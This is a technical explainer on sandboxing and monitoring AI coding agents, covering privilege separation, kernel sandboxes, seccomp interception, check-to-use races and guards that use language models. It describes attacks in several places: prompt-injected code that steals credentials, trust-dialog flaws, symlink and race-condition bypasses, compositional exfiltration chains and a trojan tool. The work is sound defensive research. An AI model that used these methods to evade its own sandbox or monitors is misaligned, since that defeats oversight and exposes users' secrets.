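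Rashidi checked two flaws of this kind against the US National Vulnerability Database. CVE-2025-59536 (severity 8.8 out of 10) affected versions before 1.0.111 and let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. CVE-2026-21852 (severity 7.5), which Anthropic patched in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust.

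Rashidi likens the first flaw to a check-to-use race, in which the thing checked changes before the program uses it. The comparison is loose because the program used the settings before checking them, so the flaw didn't require anything to change.

Anthropic fixed each case by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it parses or executes the project's configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening on a local port with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. The fix doesn't limit what a hook can do once the user has agreed. A developer who accepts the prompt to start work may still be allowing code to run that she hasn't read.

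### Privilege separation

The standard way to handle untrusted code in a trusted process is to split the process, which is called privilege separation. The part exposed to untrusted input has few rights. To do anything beyond them, it sends a request to a small privileged part, which approves or rejects the request and carries out any approved action itself.

OpenSSH, which many administrators use to log in to remote machines, is the usual model. Its server needs high privileges to check passwords and start sessions for any user, but it also has to process messages from strangers who haven't logged in. If one process does both jobs, a bug in the message-handling code can give a stranger control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles the network traffic, running under an account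 with almost no rights and seeing only an empty directory on the disk. A privileged monitor waits for its requests.

When a stranger sends a password, the child passes it to the monitor, which checks it and returns only the result. The monitor accepts a few types of request, each only at the stage of the login where it makes sense. An attacker who takes over the child can send requests but can't read the password file or declare himself logged in.

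*Ring-0 by Default* lists privilege separation among the protections that agents lack. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, and the title refers to it because whatever the model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority. A sandbox or a permission prompt reduces that authority at the agent's boundary, but does not create a second level of privilege inside it. Sub-agents, which an agent launches to handle parts of a task, inherit its permissions.

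The developer's status report could use the OpenSSH pattern as follows:

1. The build tools and `report.py` run in a process that can read and write the repository. It has no access to her home directory or the network, and no login for the reporting service.
2. A small program called a broker runs under a different account and holds that login.
3. The script sends the broker one kind of message, containing the build's result and a short comment.
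4. The broker checks the message's format and length, then submits it to the one service it is set up to use.

The README may still lead the model to write a script that looks for the cloud credentials, but the script can't open the file that contains them, and the broker doesn't accept any request to read it.

This protection depends on the broker accepting only a narrow set of requests. If it also accepted a request to run any command with the developer's rights, it would be another confused deputy, and the split would achieve very little. Even the comment field could carry confidential source code out of the repository. Logging in over a network needs only a few well-defined requests, whereas an agent's next task may need one that nobody has defined. Each new type of request gives the privileged broker more to check, and some of those checks will depend on what the user meant.

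### What PRISM and enclawed move out of reach

Two projects add protection to OpenClaw but differ on whether a plugin can provide it. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) adds a plugin to the existing gateway's process, where it uses ten hooks to examine messages, tool calls and results. The plugin can refuse a tool call, for example because the command contains suspicious shell syntax or the session has accumulated too many warning signs. Optional helper processes, known as sidecars, scan suspicious text, monitor selected files for changes and give operators a dashboard. Another sidecar, a proxy, can apply policy to tool calls if the operator routes them through it.

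The sidecars are outside the gateway's memory, so a rogue plugin can't rewrite them as it could rewrite PRISM's own plugin. But most decisions still take effect through PRISM's plugin, and a scanner can't act on text it doesn't receive. If the scanner fails, PRISM raises the session's risk score by a limited amount but doesn't block the action at that stage. Li assumes that the gateway process and the host retain basic integrity, and excludes a complete compromise of the host. PRISM therefore defends against hostile messages, web pages and tool results, but offers much less protection against hostile code inside the gateway.

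Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, argues that a security plugin is the wrong place for the boundary, because it loads through the same unverified path as the plugins it is supposed to restrain. enclawed is a modified copy of OpenClaw that activates its policy at process start, before it imports any plugin. The strict version loads only modules with valid signatures, and an extension that needs network access must also list the hosts it will contact. Operators set a variable to choose between the strict version and one that only warns. enclawed reads this variable once at start-up and then fixes it for the life of the process. Metere also removed unwanted modules from the source code, so that nobody can enable them by mistake during an upgrade.

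These measures deal with late checks and unknown plugins, but they don't put an approved plugin in a separate process. A signature shows who vouched for a module, not that its code is harmless, so the operator must still trust the signers, the signed code and the host. Metere reports 356 passing tests, 95 of them adversarial, including attempts to change the list of trusted signers and to get around the network rules. The tests are the project's own, so they are weaker evidence than an outside attack would be.

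Li argues for a plugin because a modified copy must be updated whenever OpenClaw changes, and one that falls behind may miss security fixes. Metere replies that OpenClaw can't adopt strict defaults without breaking the product its users want. PRISM's assumption about the gateway may be reasonable for someone who installs no third-party plugins. Otherwise, enclawed's control over what loads matters more, though running each plugin in a separate process would also protect against mistakes in that control.

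### Where the agent loop should run

When designers split an agent, they must decide which side runs the loop. Anthropic has tried both options in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork uses a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel and disk. On the user's machine, the VM can access only a folder she selects and Cowork's configuration folder. Her credentials stay outside the VM, in the host's keychain.

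In the first version of Cowork, the loop ran inside the VM along with the code that Claude wrote. Unlike in Claude Code, no process outside the VM had the authority to exempt a command from confinement. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault.

Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the VM. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the VM still limits file and network access for any code the agent runs there. If Claude wrote `report.py` in Cowork, the script would still have no cloud credentials to read, wherever the loop ran. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms also operate outside its kernel, so they would still work even if the agent's code gained full control inside the VM.

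Moving the loop from the VM to the host better protects a guard in the loop, because code in the VM can no longer tamper with the loop's memory. But a flaw in the loop now matters more. If the loop mishandled a project's configuration, as Claude Code once did, the attacker's code could run on the user's machine rather than in the VM.

The guarantee also covers only what runs inside the VM. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the VM as well. These are programs on the user's machine that offer tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They were hard to audit in the VM and broke when it changed, and some needed to communicate with databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. If a server can read files in the user's home directory, a tool call can reach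 those files without going through the VM, and only the server's own rules or a guard in the loop can block the call.

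## How does a sandbox confine an agent's files and processes?

A sandbox restricts the processes that tool calls start. It works below the harness, so its limits still apply once a script such as `report.py` is running. If the enforcement code is correct and the configuration lists the right files and connections, no process inside the sandbox can read, change or contact anything outside it. A process can still read, corrupt or delete any file that the configuration lets it use.

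The host's kernel, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or a language runtime enforces the confinement, depending on the kind of sandbox. These kinds differ in how much of the host the confined code shares with other programs, and a flaw in any shared part could let that code escape.

### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

Linux can give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. Each view is called a namespace. Bubblewrap, the tool behind Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, starts a program with an empty file tree and adds only the directories its caller names. With the argument `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, for example, the program can read the host's `/usr` but not write to it. If the caller leaves out the home directory, `report.py` can't open `~/.aws/credentials`, because its view contains no such file.

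Bubblewrap's maintainers warn that the protection depends entirely on these arguments. According to the Arch Linux manual page *bwrap*, the tool always creates a separate file tree but separates the network only if the caller requests it. A caller can also weaken the sandbox by including the socket (a channel between processes) of D-Bus, which Linux programs use to call one another. A confined process can then send a request to a service on the host to run commands for it.

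Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves files visible but restricts access to them. A process gives the kernel a set of rules, such as permission to read anything under `/usr` but write only in the repository, and then applies them to itself. The rules also bind every child process it later starts, and the process can add restrictions but never remove them (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Landlock can also limit network ports, but only on newer kernels.

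Salaün recommends that programs drop the rules an older kernel doesn't support and enforce the rest. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox built on Landlock, instead refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12. Salaün's advice suits a program that restricts itself in case it has a bug. Refusing to run is safer for an agent that runs strangers' scripts, since its user may have relaxed other checks, relying on the sandbox.

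On macOS, Seatbelt also enforces a written policy in the kernel. A container combines namespaces, resource limits, a system-call filter and an image that supplies the program's own files and libraries.

A process in any of these sandboxes still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so the kernel has to handle every permitted call correctly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on server clusters, states that one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape from a container and therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code. An entire operating-system kernel is also far larger than anything Anderson would have considered small enough to verify. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer depends on the assumed attacker.

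### Sandboxes with a kernel of their own

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the confined code and the host. It intercepts the code's system calls and answers them itself, so the code has far less contact with the host's kernel. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) notes that gVisor also confines itself with Linux's own isolation features. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor therefore still has to get past the host's kernel.

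This arrangement makes some operations slower. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. Neither delay mattered much there, because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from the model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads many more files, so it would probably be noticeably slower.

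In a virtual machine, `report.py` sends its system calls to a complete guest kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the guest, and must also break the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel and only a few simulated devices, so it starts faster and exposes less code to attack. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) reports that Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon uses for its Lambda service, has about 50,000 lines of code. But Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so its isolation still depends on part of the host's kernel being correct.

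WebAssembly, which OpenFang can use for its modules, needs no second kernel. Its confinement depends on the correctness of the runtime and of the functions that the host program offers to each module. *Efficiency in the Serverless Cloud Paradigm* (2021), a survey, describes WebAssembly's start-up time as short but lists limited language and library support as its main drawback. This drawback is serious for a coding agent, which needs the project's own compiler, package manager and tests, so WebAssembly is a better fit for small tools and plugins.

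### Start-up times

Published start-up times vary widely because researchers measure different intervals. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a workstation. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a competing virtual-machine system called Edera, reports the time from starting the virtual machine to starting a container in it, with the image already on disk.

| | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
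|---|---|---|
| **Sandlock (Landlock and system-call filters)** | about 6 ms | – |
| **Bubblewrap or the similar Firejail** | about 30 ms | – |
| **Docker container** | about 300 ms | 570 ms |
| **gVisor** | about 200 ms | 680 ms |
| **Firecracker microVM** | about 100 ms | 2,400 ms |
| **Kata Containers (a lightweight virtual machine for each container or group)** | – | 1,900 ms |

Wang and Zheng's benchmark covered only Sandlock and Docker, so their other figures are rough. Firecracker's time is a third of Docker's in one column and four times Docker's in the other. Firecracker's developers claim it reaches application code within 125 milliseconds, close to Wang and Zheng's figure, but an agent also needs its container to be ready.

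The start-up delay matters most if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. A harness that keeps one sandbox for a whole session has the delay only once. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading libraries and data, which a faster hypervisor wouldn't speed up. Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready.

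### One configuration, line by line

The following settings for Claude Code combine options from Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the product's documentation. The developer would save them in her repository as `.claude/settings.json`.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."],
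      "allowWrite": ["/tmp/build"],
      "denyWrite": [".claude"]
    }
  }
}
```

**`enabled`** makes the harness start shell commands under Bubblewrap or Seatbelt.

**`failIfUnavailable`** makes Claude Code stop if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because Bubblewrap isn't installed. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command unconfined, which makes the sandbox advisory.

The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can stop Claude from proposing to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Without that restriction, Claude may propose this, and the user decides through a permission prompt. Commands on a separate exclusion list run outside the sandbox in either case. Anthropic suggests adding `docker` to that list because it doesn't work in the sandbox.

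**`denyRead`** blocks the developer's home directory, and **`allowRead`**, which takes precedence, reopens the repository. Without these lines, commands can read the entire computer apart from certain directories, so she couldn't count on the sandbox to protect her credentials. Some build tools keep settings or downloads in the home directory, so she may have to reopen those paths too.

By default, commands can write only to the folder where Claude Code is working and its subfolders. `allowWrite` adds one scratch directory for the compiler.

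**`denyWrite`** makes the folder that holds these settings read-only.

Child processes inherit all of these limits. If `report.py` starts a shell and the shell starts an upload program, the operating system denies all three access to the credentials file.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules. A rule that forbids editing a path also applies to shell commands, because Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration. It also merges lists of paths from different settings files, so a project's settings can add to the writable paths that the developer chose for herself.

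### Three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the chip company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team considers three controls mandatory:

- block network connections to arbitrary sites;
- block writes to files outside the workspace;
- block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

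The network and file controls depend on each other. If the sandbox limited only files, `report.py` could send the repository's source code anywhere. If it limited only the network, the script could add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which the developer's shell runs when she opens a terminal. That line would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Claude Code therefore sends a sandboxed command's traffic through an egress proxy outside the sandbox. Carelessly sharing a socket can defeat both limits. For example, a process that can reach Docker's control socket can in effect take over the host.

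Wang and Zheng also let a developer divide a job into stages with different limits. The first stage might read private files without network access, then pipe its result to a second stage that has network access but can't open those files. An attacker who controls the first stage can still choose what goes into the pipe, so the second stage may have to check what it receives.

Configuration files need their own rule because they are often inside the workspace. A hook that `report.py` added to the project's settings would often run outside the sandbox at the next session, with the developer's full rights. If she commits the file to a shared repository, her colleagues may run the hook too. NVIDIA says users should edit such files by hand, and that the agent should not be able to change them even with the user's approval. The `denyWrite` line protects only Claude Code's own folder, so a developer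 who uses several agents must find and protect each agent's configuration files.

### Symbolic links

A path rule can also fail because of a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another path. A script could create a link in the repository named `notes` that points to `~/.aws`, even if the script can't open that directory itself. The agent then asks a file tool in the harness to read `notes/credentials`. If the tool only compares the text of the path with the permitted folder, it approves the request because the path appears to be inside the repository. The operating system then follows the link and opens `~/.aws/credentials`.

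Anthropic advises developers to resolve links before checking the path. The tool would then find that the link points to `~/.aws/credentials` and refuse to open it. But if the tool checks the path before opening the file, a script could replace the link in between, creating a check-to-use race. Landlock avoids this race because the kernel applies the rule as it opens the file. With Bubblewrap, the link's target doesn't exist inside the sandbox if the sandbox's file tree leaves out the home directory.

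### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA adds six controls that it recommends but doesn't call mandatory:

- block reads outside the workspace;
- run the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks and the commands that start MCP servers;
- use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's;
- ask the user again every time an action would break the isolation rules;
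- supply secrets only for the task at hand, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens;
- destroy and recreate the sandbox regularly, so that it doesn't accumulate secrets and old code.

Claude Code's sandbox leaves several of these to the user. By default it permits most file reads, it shares the host machine's kernel, and it can save the user's approval of a network host.

The list is based on what NVIDIA's testers exploited, and NVIDIA gives no success rates with and without each control. It is therefore better evidence of which attacks to expect than of how much each control helps. NVIDIA also makes a sandbox called OpenShell, so it has an interest in the subject. Red Hat, which is working with NVIDIA on OpenShell, also recommends sandboxing the entire agent on laptops that hold real credentials. It considers confining only the generated code a reasonable start for existing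 systems.

### Anthropic's three deployments

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main agent products.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| **Start-up work** | Start a container | Very little | Boot a full virtual machine |
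| **Decisions left to the user** | None | Whether to approve shell commands | None |
| **Exposed to damage** | The server-side container | The local workspace | The folders the user mounts |

In claude.ai, the container protects Anthropic's servers and its customers from one another. The code never runs on the user's computer, and the file system lasts for one session. This keeps the possible damage small but prevents the agent from working on the user's own files. Claude Code and Cowork need those files, so they run locally.

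Anthropic chose between an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine based on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do. Its example is the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file in a folder and its subfolders whose name ends in `.tmp`. A developer can work this out and decide whether to allow an exception to the sandbox, but an office worker probably can't, so Anthropic runs Cowork in a virtual machine, whose boundary doesn't depend on the user's approval.

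The rule is a good reason to give strong isolation to people who can't read commands, but a weaker reason to relax it for people who can. A developer may understand a command and still approve it without reading it, as most testers did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The better reason to give developers a lighter sandbox is convenience, since they need their own tools, ports and logins. Isolation also makes monitoring harder for companies, because security software on the host can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine and administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

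Even a light sandbox can replace many permission prompts, because the harness can run a confined command without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and employees of the company that built it may not be typical users. With fewer prompts, people might also read the remaining ones more carefully.

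These benefits depend on people turning the sandbox on. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents also used a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and university forums, and a third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users may well be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking and about having to set up their tools again.

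### Damage inside the boundary

Even a perfect virtual machine doesn't protect the folder that the user mounts in it. Prasakis acknowledges that an agent in his microVM sandbox can read, edit or destroy everything in the current directory. The directory may contain secrets, such as access tokens in a project's `.env` file. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, testers describe persuading agents to reveal credentials from their environments in ordinary chat replies, even where network controls prevented a direct upload.

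Some designs reduce the damage an agent can do. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Sandlock can hold a command's changes in a separate layer, which the developer can merge, discard or keep for inspection. This lets the developer recover a deleted directory, but it can't undo an upload.

An attack can also leave the sandbox later, through files in the workspace. NVIDIA advises against letting an agent write to any location from which something will later be executed. Developers can't fully follow this advice with a coding agent, because its job is to write code that someone will run. If the agent adds a harmful line to the project's test script and a developer runs the tests in her own terminal, that line runs with all her permissions, even though the kernel and the configuration worked as intended. She can run the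 tests in a sandbox too, or read the change first and rely on her own judgement.

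## What can system-call interception decide, and what can it not see?

A developer writes most of a sandbox's rules before the agent has decided what to run. But some decisions depend on facts known only during the run, such as which address a host name resolves to, or whether an installer has finished and a third-party test suite is about to start. System-call interception lets an operator decide on each request as the program makes it. How good that decision is depends on how much of the request the checking program receives and whether the request can change after the check.

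### Methods of interception

On Linux, a seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call a process makes. The filter receives the call's number and its arguments as plain integers. It can allow the call, make it fail, kill the process or refer the call to another process. If an argument is a pointer, which is the memory address of some data, the filter receives the address but can't read the data.

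With seccomp notification, the filter refers selected calls to a supervisor, a more privileged process outside the sandbox. The kernel suspends the calling thread until the supervisor replies.

Tracing uses ptrace, the interface behind many debuggers, to stop a process at each system call. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, rate ptrace poor for efficiency because every stop requires switching between the process, the kernel and the tracer. A process can also have only one tracer at a time, so a malicious process can block the monitor by filling that role itself.

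A user-space kernel such as gVisor answers the intercepted calls itself.

With eBPF, an administrator loads small programs into the running kernel, which first checks that they will finish and stay within their own memory. An eBPF program can run at the entry to a system call, or deeper in the kernel at a security hook, a point where Linux's security modules can refuse an operation. Houssel and colleagues found that recording events at security hooks increased processor time by 0.89% for a web server, 7.27% for writing files and 1.13% for starting processes. Loading such a program generally requires administrator rights, which a coding agent on a developer's laptop often lacks.

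### One file-open call

If `report.py` tries to open `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`, Python makes the system call `openat`. The call's arguments include the address of the path in the script's memory and flags that specify reading or writing.

When a program calls `openat`, a seccomp filter receives the system-call number, the flags and the memory address of the file path. It can refuse calls whose flags request writing. It can also refuse every `openat`, but then Python couldn't load its own libraries. It can't distinguish a credentials file from a README, because it can't read the path stored at that address.

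A supervisor can go further:

1. The filter refers the call, and the kernel suspends the script's thread.
2. The supervisor receives the call's number, its arguments and the identity of the process. It uses the address to read the path from the script's memory.
3. It compares the path with its policy.
4. It returns an error, performs the operation on the script's behalf, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

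If the supervisor returns an error, Python reports that permission was denied and the file stays closed. If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from the script's memory again.

### The check-to-use race

That second reading creates a check-to-use race. A script can have several threads that share memory. One thread tries to open `/repo/config.json`, and the supervisor reads that path and approves it. If another thread overwrites the path with `/home/dev/.aws/credentials` before the kernel resumes the call, the kernel opens the credentials file, which the supervisor never checked.

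Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) are exposed to this because they take at least one pointer into the program's memory. Of these, 96 point to a file name or file handle and 8 to a network address, which is enough to conceal the main steps of an attack. Most of the others point to buffers or options that monitoring tools rarely record. An attacker can also control the timing, because a program that handles its own page faults can make the kernel wait for a piece of memory while another thread changes it.

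The race affects any mechanism that checks pointer arguments on entry to a system call, including eBPF programs attached there. An eBPF program at a security hook is much less vulnerable because it runs after the kernel has copied the arguments into its own memory.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock around this problem. It makes each decision at the earliest point where the decision is sound. Restrictions known before the program starts, such as which directories it may read or which system calls it may never make, go into Landlock or a seccomp filter. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on run-time information, such as the address a connection will reach or the arguments of a program about to start. If neither layer can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

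Fixed rules in the kernel are faster because they don't need a reply from another process. For file paths they are also safer, since Landlock isn't vulnerable to the race. Sandlock therefore doesn't pass path strings to the developer's run-time policy. To forbid a path during the run, the policy updates the rules.

For network connections, the supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the script's socket. The original call never resumes, so a later change to the address in the script's memory has no effect.

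Starting a program is harder because the system call `execve` replaces the program inside the calling process. The supervisor can't do that on the process's behalf, so the original call has to resume. Before reading the call's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them. If it can't freeze them, perhaps because the machine's settings forbid tracing, it refuses to start the program.

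Wang and Zheng don't treat a program's name or arguments as a security boundary, because matching them has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands. The arguments are more useful as a sign that a task has moved to a new stage. For instance, a package installer needs the network, but the tests that follow may not. When the test program starts, the developer's policy can withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

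### What Sandlock costs

A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, of which about 5 were start-up overhead. Docker took about 44 times as long in the same test, on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. Wang and Zheng also ran the Redis database under both. Redis ran at its unconfined speed under Sandlock, to within measurement noise, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker.

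The Redis result mostly reflects the fixed rules, because the test used Sandlock's default settings. When the supervisor handled every network message, the time for a short request and reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Docker took 19 microseconds because its established connections don't leave the kernel. The difference is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model, but it might matter for a program that exchanges thousands of small messages.

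Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of file, network and resource limits, all of which Sandlock passed. None included a hostile thread trying to win the race, so the argument for that protection is based on Sandlock's design.

### From a formal policy to system-call rules

A developer who writes system-call rules by hand can easily forget that Linux offers several ways to do the same thing. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the rules from a more abstract policy, and is meant to defend against an agent that is itself hostile.

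The policy lists entities, such as files, processes and sockets, and sets permissions on them for three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and a stricter sandbox for external scripts. One permission, "visible", lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. Before deployment, a solver (a program that looks for contradictions in logical formulas) checks the configuration against general requirements, for example that the sandbox never has a permission the agent lacks.

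The policy can also depend on what has already happened. ClawLess expresses one such rule as

Read ∈ P(*f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □¬Write ∈ P(*s*, Agent),

where *f* is a sensitive file, *s* is an outgoing socket and □ means "at all later times". Once the agent has read the file at time *t*, it may never again write to the socket. Before that, it can use the network normally.

A compiler then translates the permissions into system calls. Permission to read a file covers `read`, `mmap` and `sendfile`, while permission to write to a socket covers `sendto` and `sendmsg`. Some calls need more than one permission. For example, `sendfile` copies data straight from a file to a socket, so it requires permission to read the file and to write to the socket. An eBPF program at the entry to every system call looks up the call's number and jumps to the handler for that call. The operator can replace a handler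 while the agent is running.

The solver can show that a configuration obeys the stated requirements, but the translation could still miss a way to reach a file or the network. For example, Linux's io_uring interface lets a program put file and network requests in a queue shared with the kernel, so a handler for `read` never runs for those requests. ClawLess also checks calls at their entry, where Houssel and colleagues found that pointer arguments are open to the race. eBPF programs at that point normally record calls rather than refuse them, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how a failed check stops a call. They also report no measurements or attacks, so ClawLess is stronger evidence that designers can state such policies precisely than that its monitor enforces them.

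### A fresh worker for every turn

A process can't loosen its own Landlock rules, so if it ran several tools in turn, each tool's restrictions would carry over to the next. CompGuard, described in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), avoids this by starting a new worker process for each turn. An unconfined supervisor gives the worker only the files, network destinations and environment variables that the current tool has declared, and kills the worker and its children when the tool finishes. Creating a worker takes about 1.8 milliseconds, and the security checks add about 61 microseconds.

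Files in the workspace remain after the worker is gone, and they can carry a secret from one tool to the next. In Shah and Kathrotia's example, a configuration checker reads the project's `.env` file and writes a report to a scratch file, but has no network access. A notifier reads a summary file and posts it to the team's website, but may not read credentials. If the agent runs the checker and then gives its report to the notifier, the credentials leave the machine, although each tool has stayed within its permissions.

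CompGuard therefore also records which files and values derive from secrets, and checks this record before data leaves. In tests on 280 chains of this general kind, unprotected agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 79.6%. With CompGuard, a strict inspection afterwards found traces of harm in two runs. In one, 18 bytes of a planted secret reached a listener on the same machine before CompGuard killed the worker. The kernel rules alone blocked attacks that injected shell commands or installed hooks in forbidden places, but stopping credential theft also required the record of where data came from.

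That record depends on CompGuard recognising secrets, which it does by looking for names such as `TOKEN` or `PASSWORD` and for strings that appear random. A secret with an ordinary name and a value that doesn't look random could escape it. CompGuard also raised false alarms in 2 of 100 ordinary tasks, both involving certificates. Shah and Kathrotia wrote the attack suite, so an outsider who studied the detection rules might evade them more often.

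### The gap in meaning

At the system-call boundary, an upload is a request to write bytes to a socket. The request identifies a destination, but not whose information the bytes contain or who wanted it sent. If the program has encrypted the data, as most web clients do, inspecting the bytes doesn't reveal their contents. A status report that contains the developer's keys can produce the same sequence of calls as one that doesn't.

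In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions. He divides those actions into four classes and rates how well enforcement in the kernel alone can handle each.

| Class | Example | Kernel-level enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden:** always blocked | Sending data to a known malicious site | Strong |
| **Context-dependent deny:** normally allowed, but blocked because of what happened earlier | E-mailing an outsider straight after reading customer records | Weak |
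| **Context-dependent allow:** normally blocked, but justified by the user's request | Deleting database records after the user asks to clean up test data | Not feasible |
| **Context-dependent defer:** held until more is known | Changing a credential outside the usual maintenance period | Limited |

Errico rates the kernel highest of his four architectures for resistance to bypass and lowest for access to context. He concludes that a kernel monitor can't meet the specification by itself and should back up a check that has access to the user's request and the session's history.

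These ratings come from his analysis rather than from tests, and "weak" is a little harsh for the second class. ClawLess's rule about sensitive files is a context-dependent denial, and a kernel monitor can apply it because reading the file and writing to the socket are both system calls. But this crude rule would also stop the agent from deploying the developer's program at her request, because deployment requires reading her cloud credentials and then contacting the cloud provider.

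The rating for deferral also combines two abilities, pausing a system call and ending the pause. A supervisor can easily hold a call for any length of time, but it needs information from the harness or a person to end the pause.

### Putting a model behind the kernel boundary

If the missing information is in the conversation, a supervisor could pass it to a language model along with the system call. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does this for coding agents. Its model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's reason for making it and the system call the tool has just attempted. The model judges how necessary the system call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the call appears, the more certain the model must be of its safety. A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, so the tool can continue running.

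One attack used to test AgentBouncer involves a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a proposed code change as advertised and then deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The deletion does not appear in the tool call or its output, so a guard in the harness has no sign of it. A competing monitor, AgentSentinel, detected the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent completed its task.

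AgentBouncer's decisions are binding but sometimes wrong. Across 340 attacks, it reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, so 36 attacks still succeeded. Agents solved about as many ordinary tasks with it (72.94%) as without it (71.47%), but took 47 seconds longer per task.

Two of AgentBouncer's design choices could cause further misses. It gives the model the agent's reason, which is useful context, but an agent that has followed an injected instruction may repeat the attacker's justification. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from its own classifier to avoid this problem. AgentBouncer also saves approvals so that it doesn't have to consult the model on every call, and it can extend the approval of one file to everything in its parent folder. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, because a later tool call may open another file in that folder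 for a different purpose.

### AgentKernel's allowlist

Zou and colleagues make the judgement earlier. AgentKernel evaluates the meaning of a tool call before the tool starts, and produces an allowlist of files and network destinations. A privileged program then installs the list in the kernel through eBPF. The tool starts only after that, and every process it launches inherits the same limits. The paper states the guarantee as

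Allow(*t*) = SemanticEval(*t*, *S*_max, *M*_t, taint).

Here *t* is the tool call, *S*_max is the most this agent may ever do, *M*_t is the set of permissions the tool declares in its manifest, and taint stands for labels that mark data from untrusted or secret sources. The guarantee is that no process the tool starts can make a system call outside Allow(*t*), however the tool is written.

The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the evaluation is right. If SemanticEval wrongly allows `report.py` to read the credentials and upload a report, the kernel will enforce that allowlist, and the guarantee will hold even as the script sends the credentials off the machine. Ruling out harm also requires assuming that the manifest is no broader than the tool needs, that the labels are correct and that the evaluation interpreted the user's request correctly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong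 labels can produce an overly permissive allowlist. For ambiguous calls, the evaluation may also consult a language model, and such judges miss some harmful calls.

AgentKernel combines permissions by intersection, so a mistaken evaluation can grant only permissions that the operator gave the agent and the tool also declared. For a tool with one narrow purpose, such as sending calendar invitations, this may be enough to make mistakes harmless. A shell tool has to declare almost everything a developer might do, so its manifest excludes very little. Most of the protection then depends on *S*_max, which a fixed sandbox could also enforce, or on guessing what a script will need from a command such as `python report.py`.

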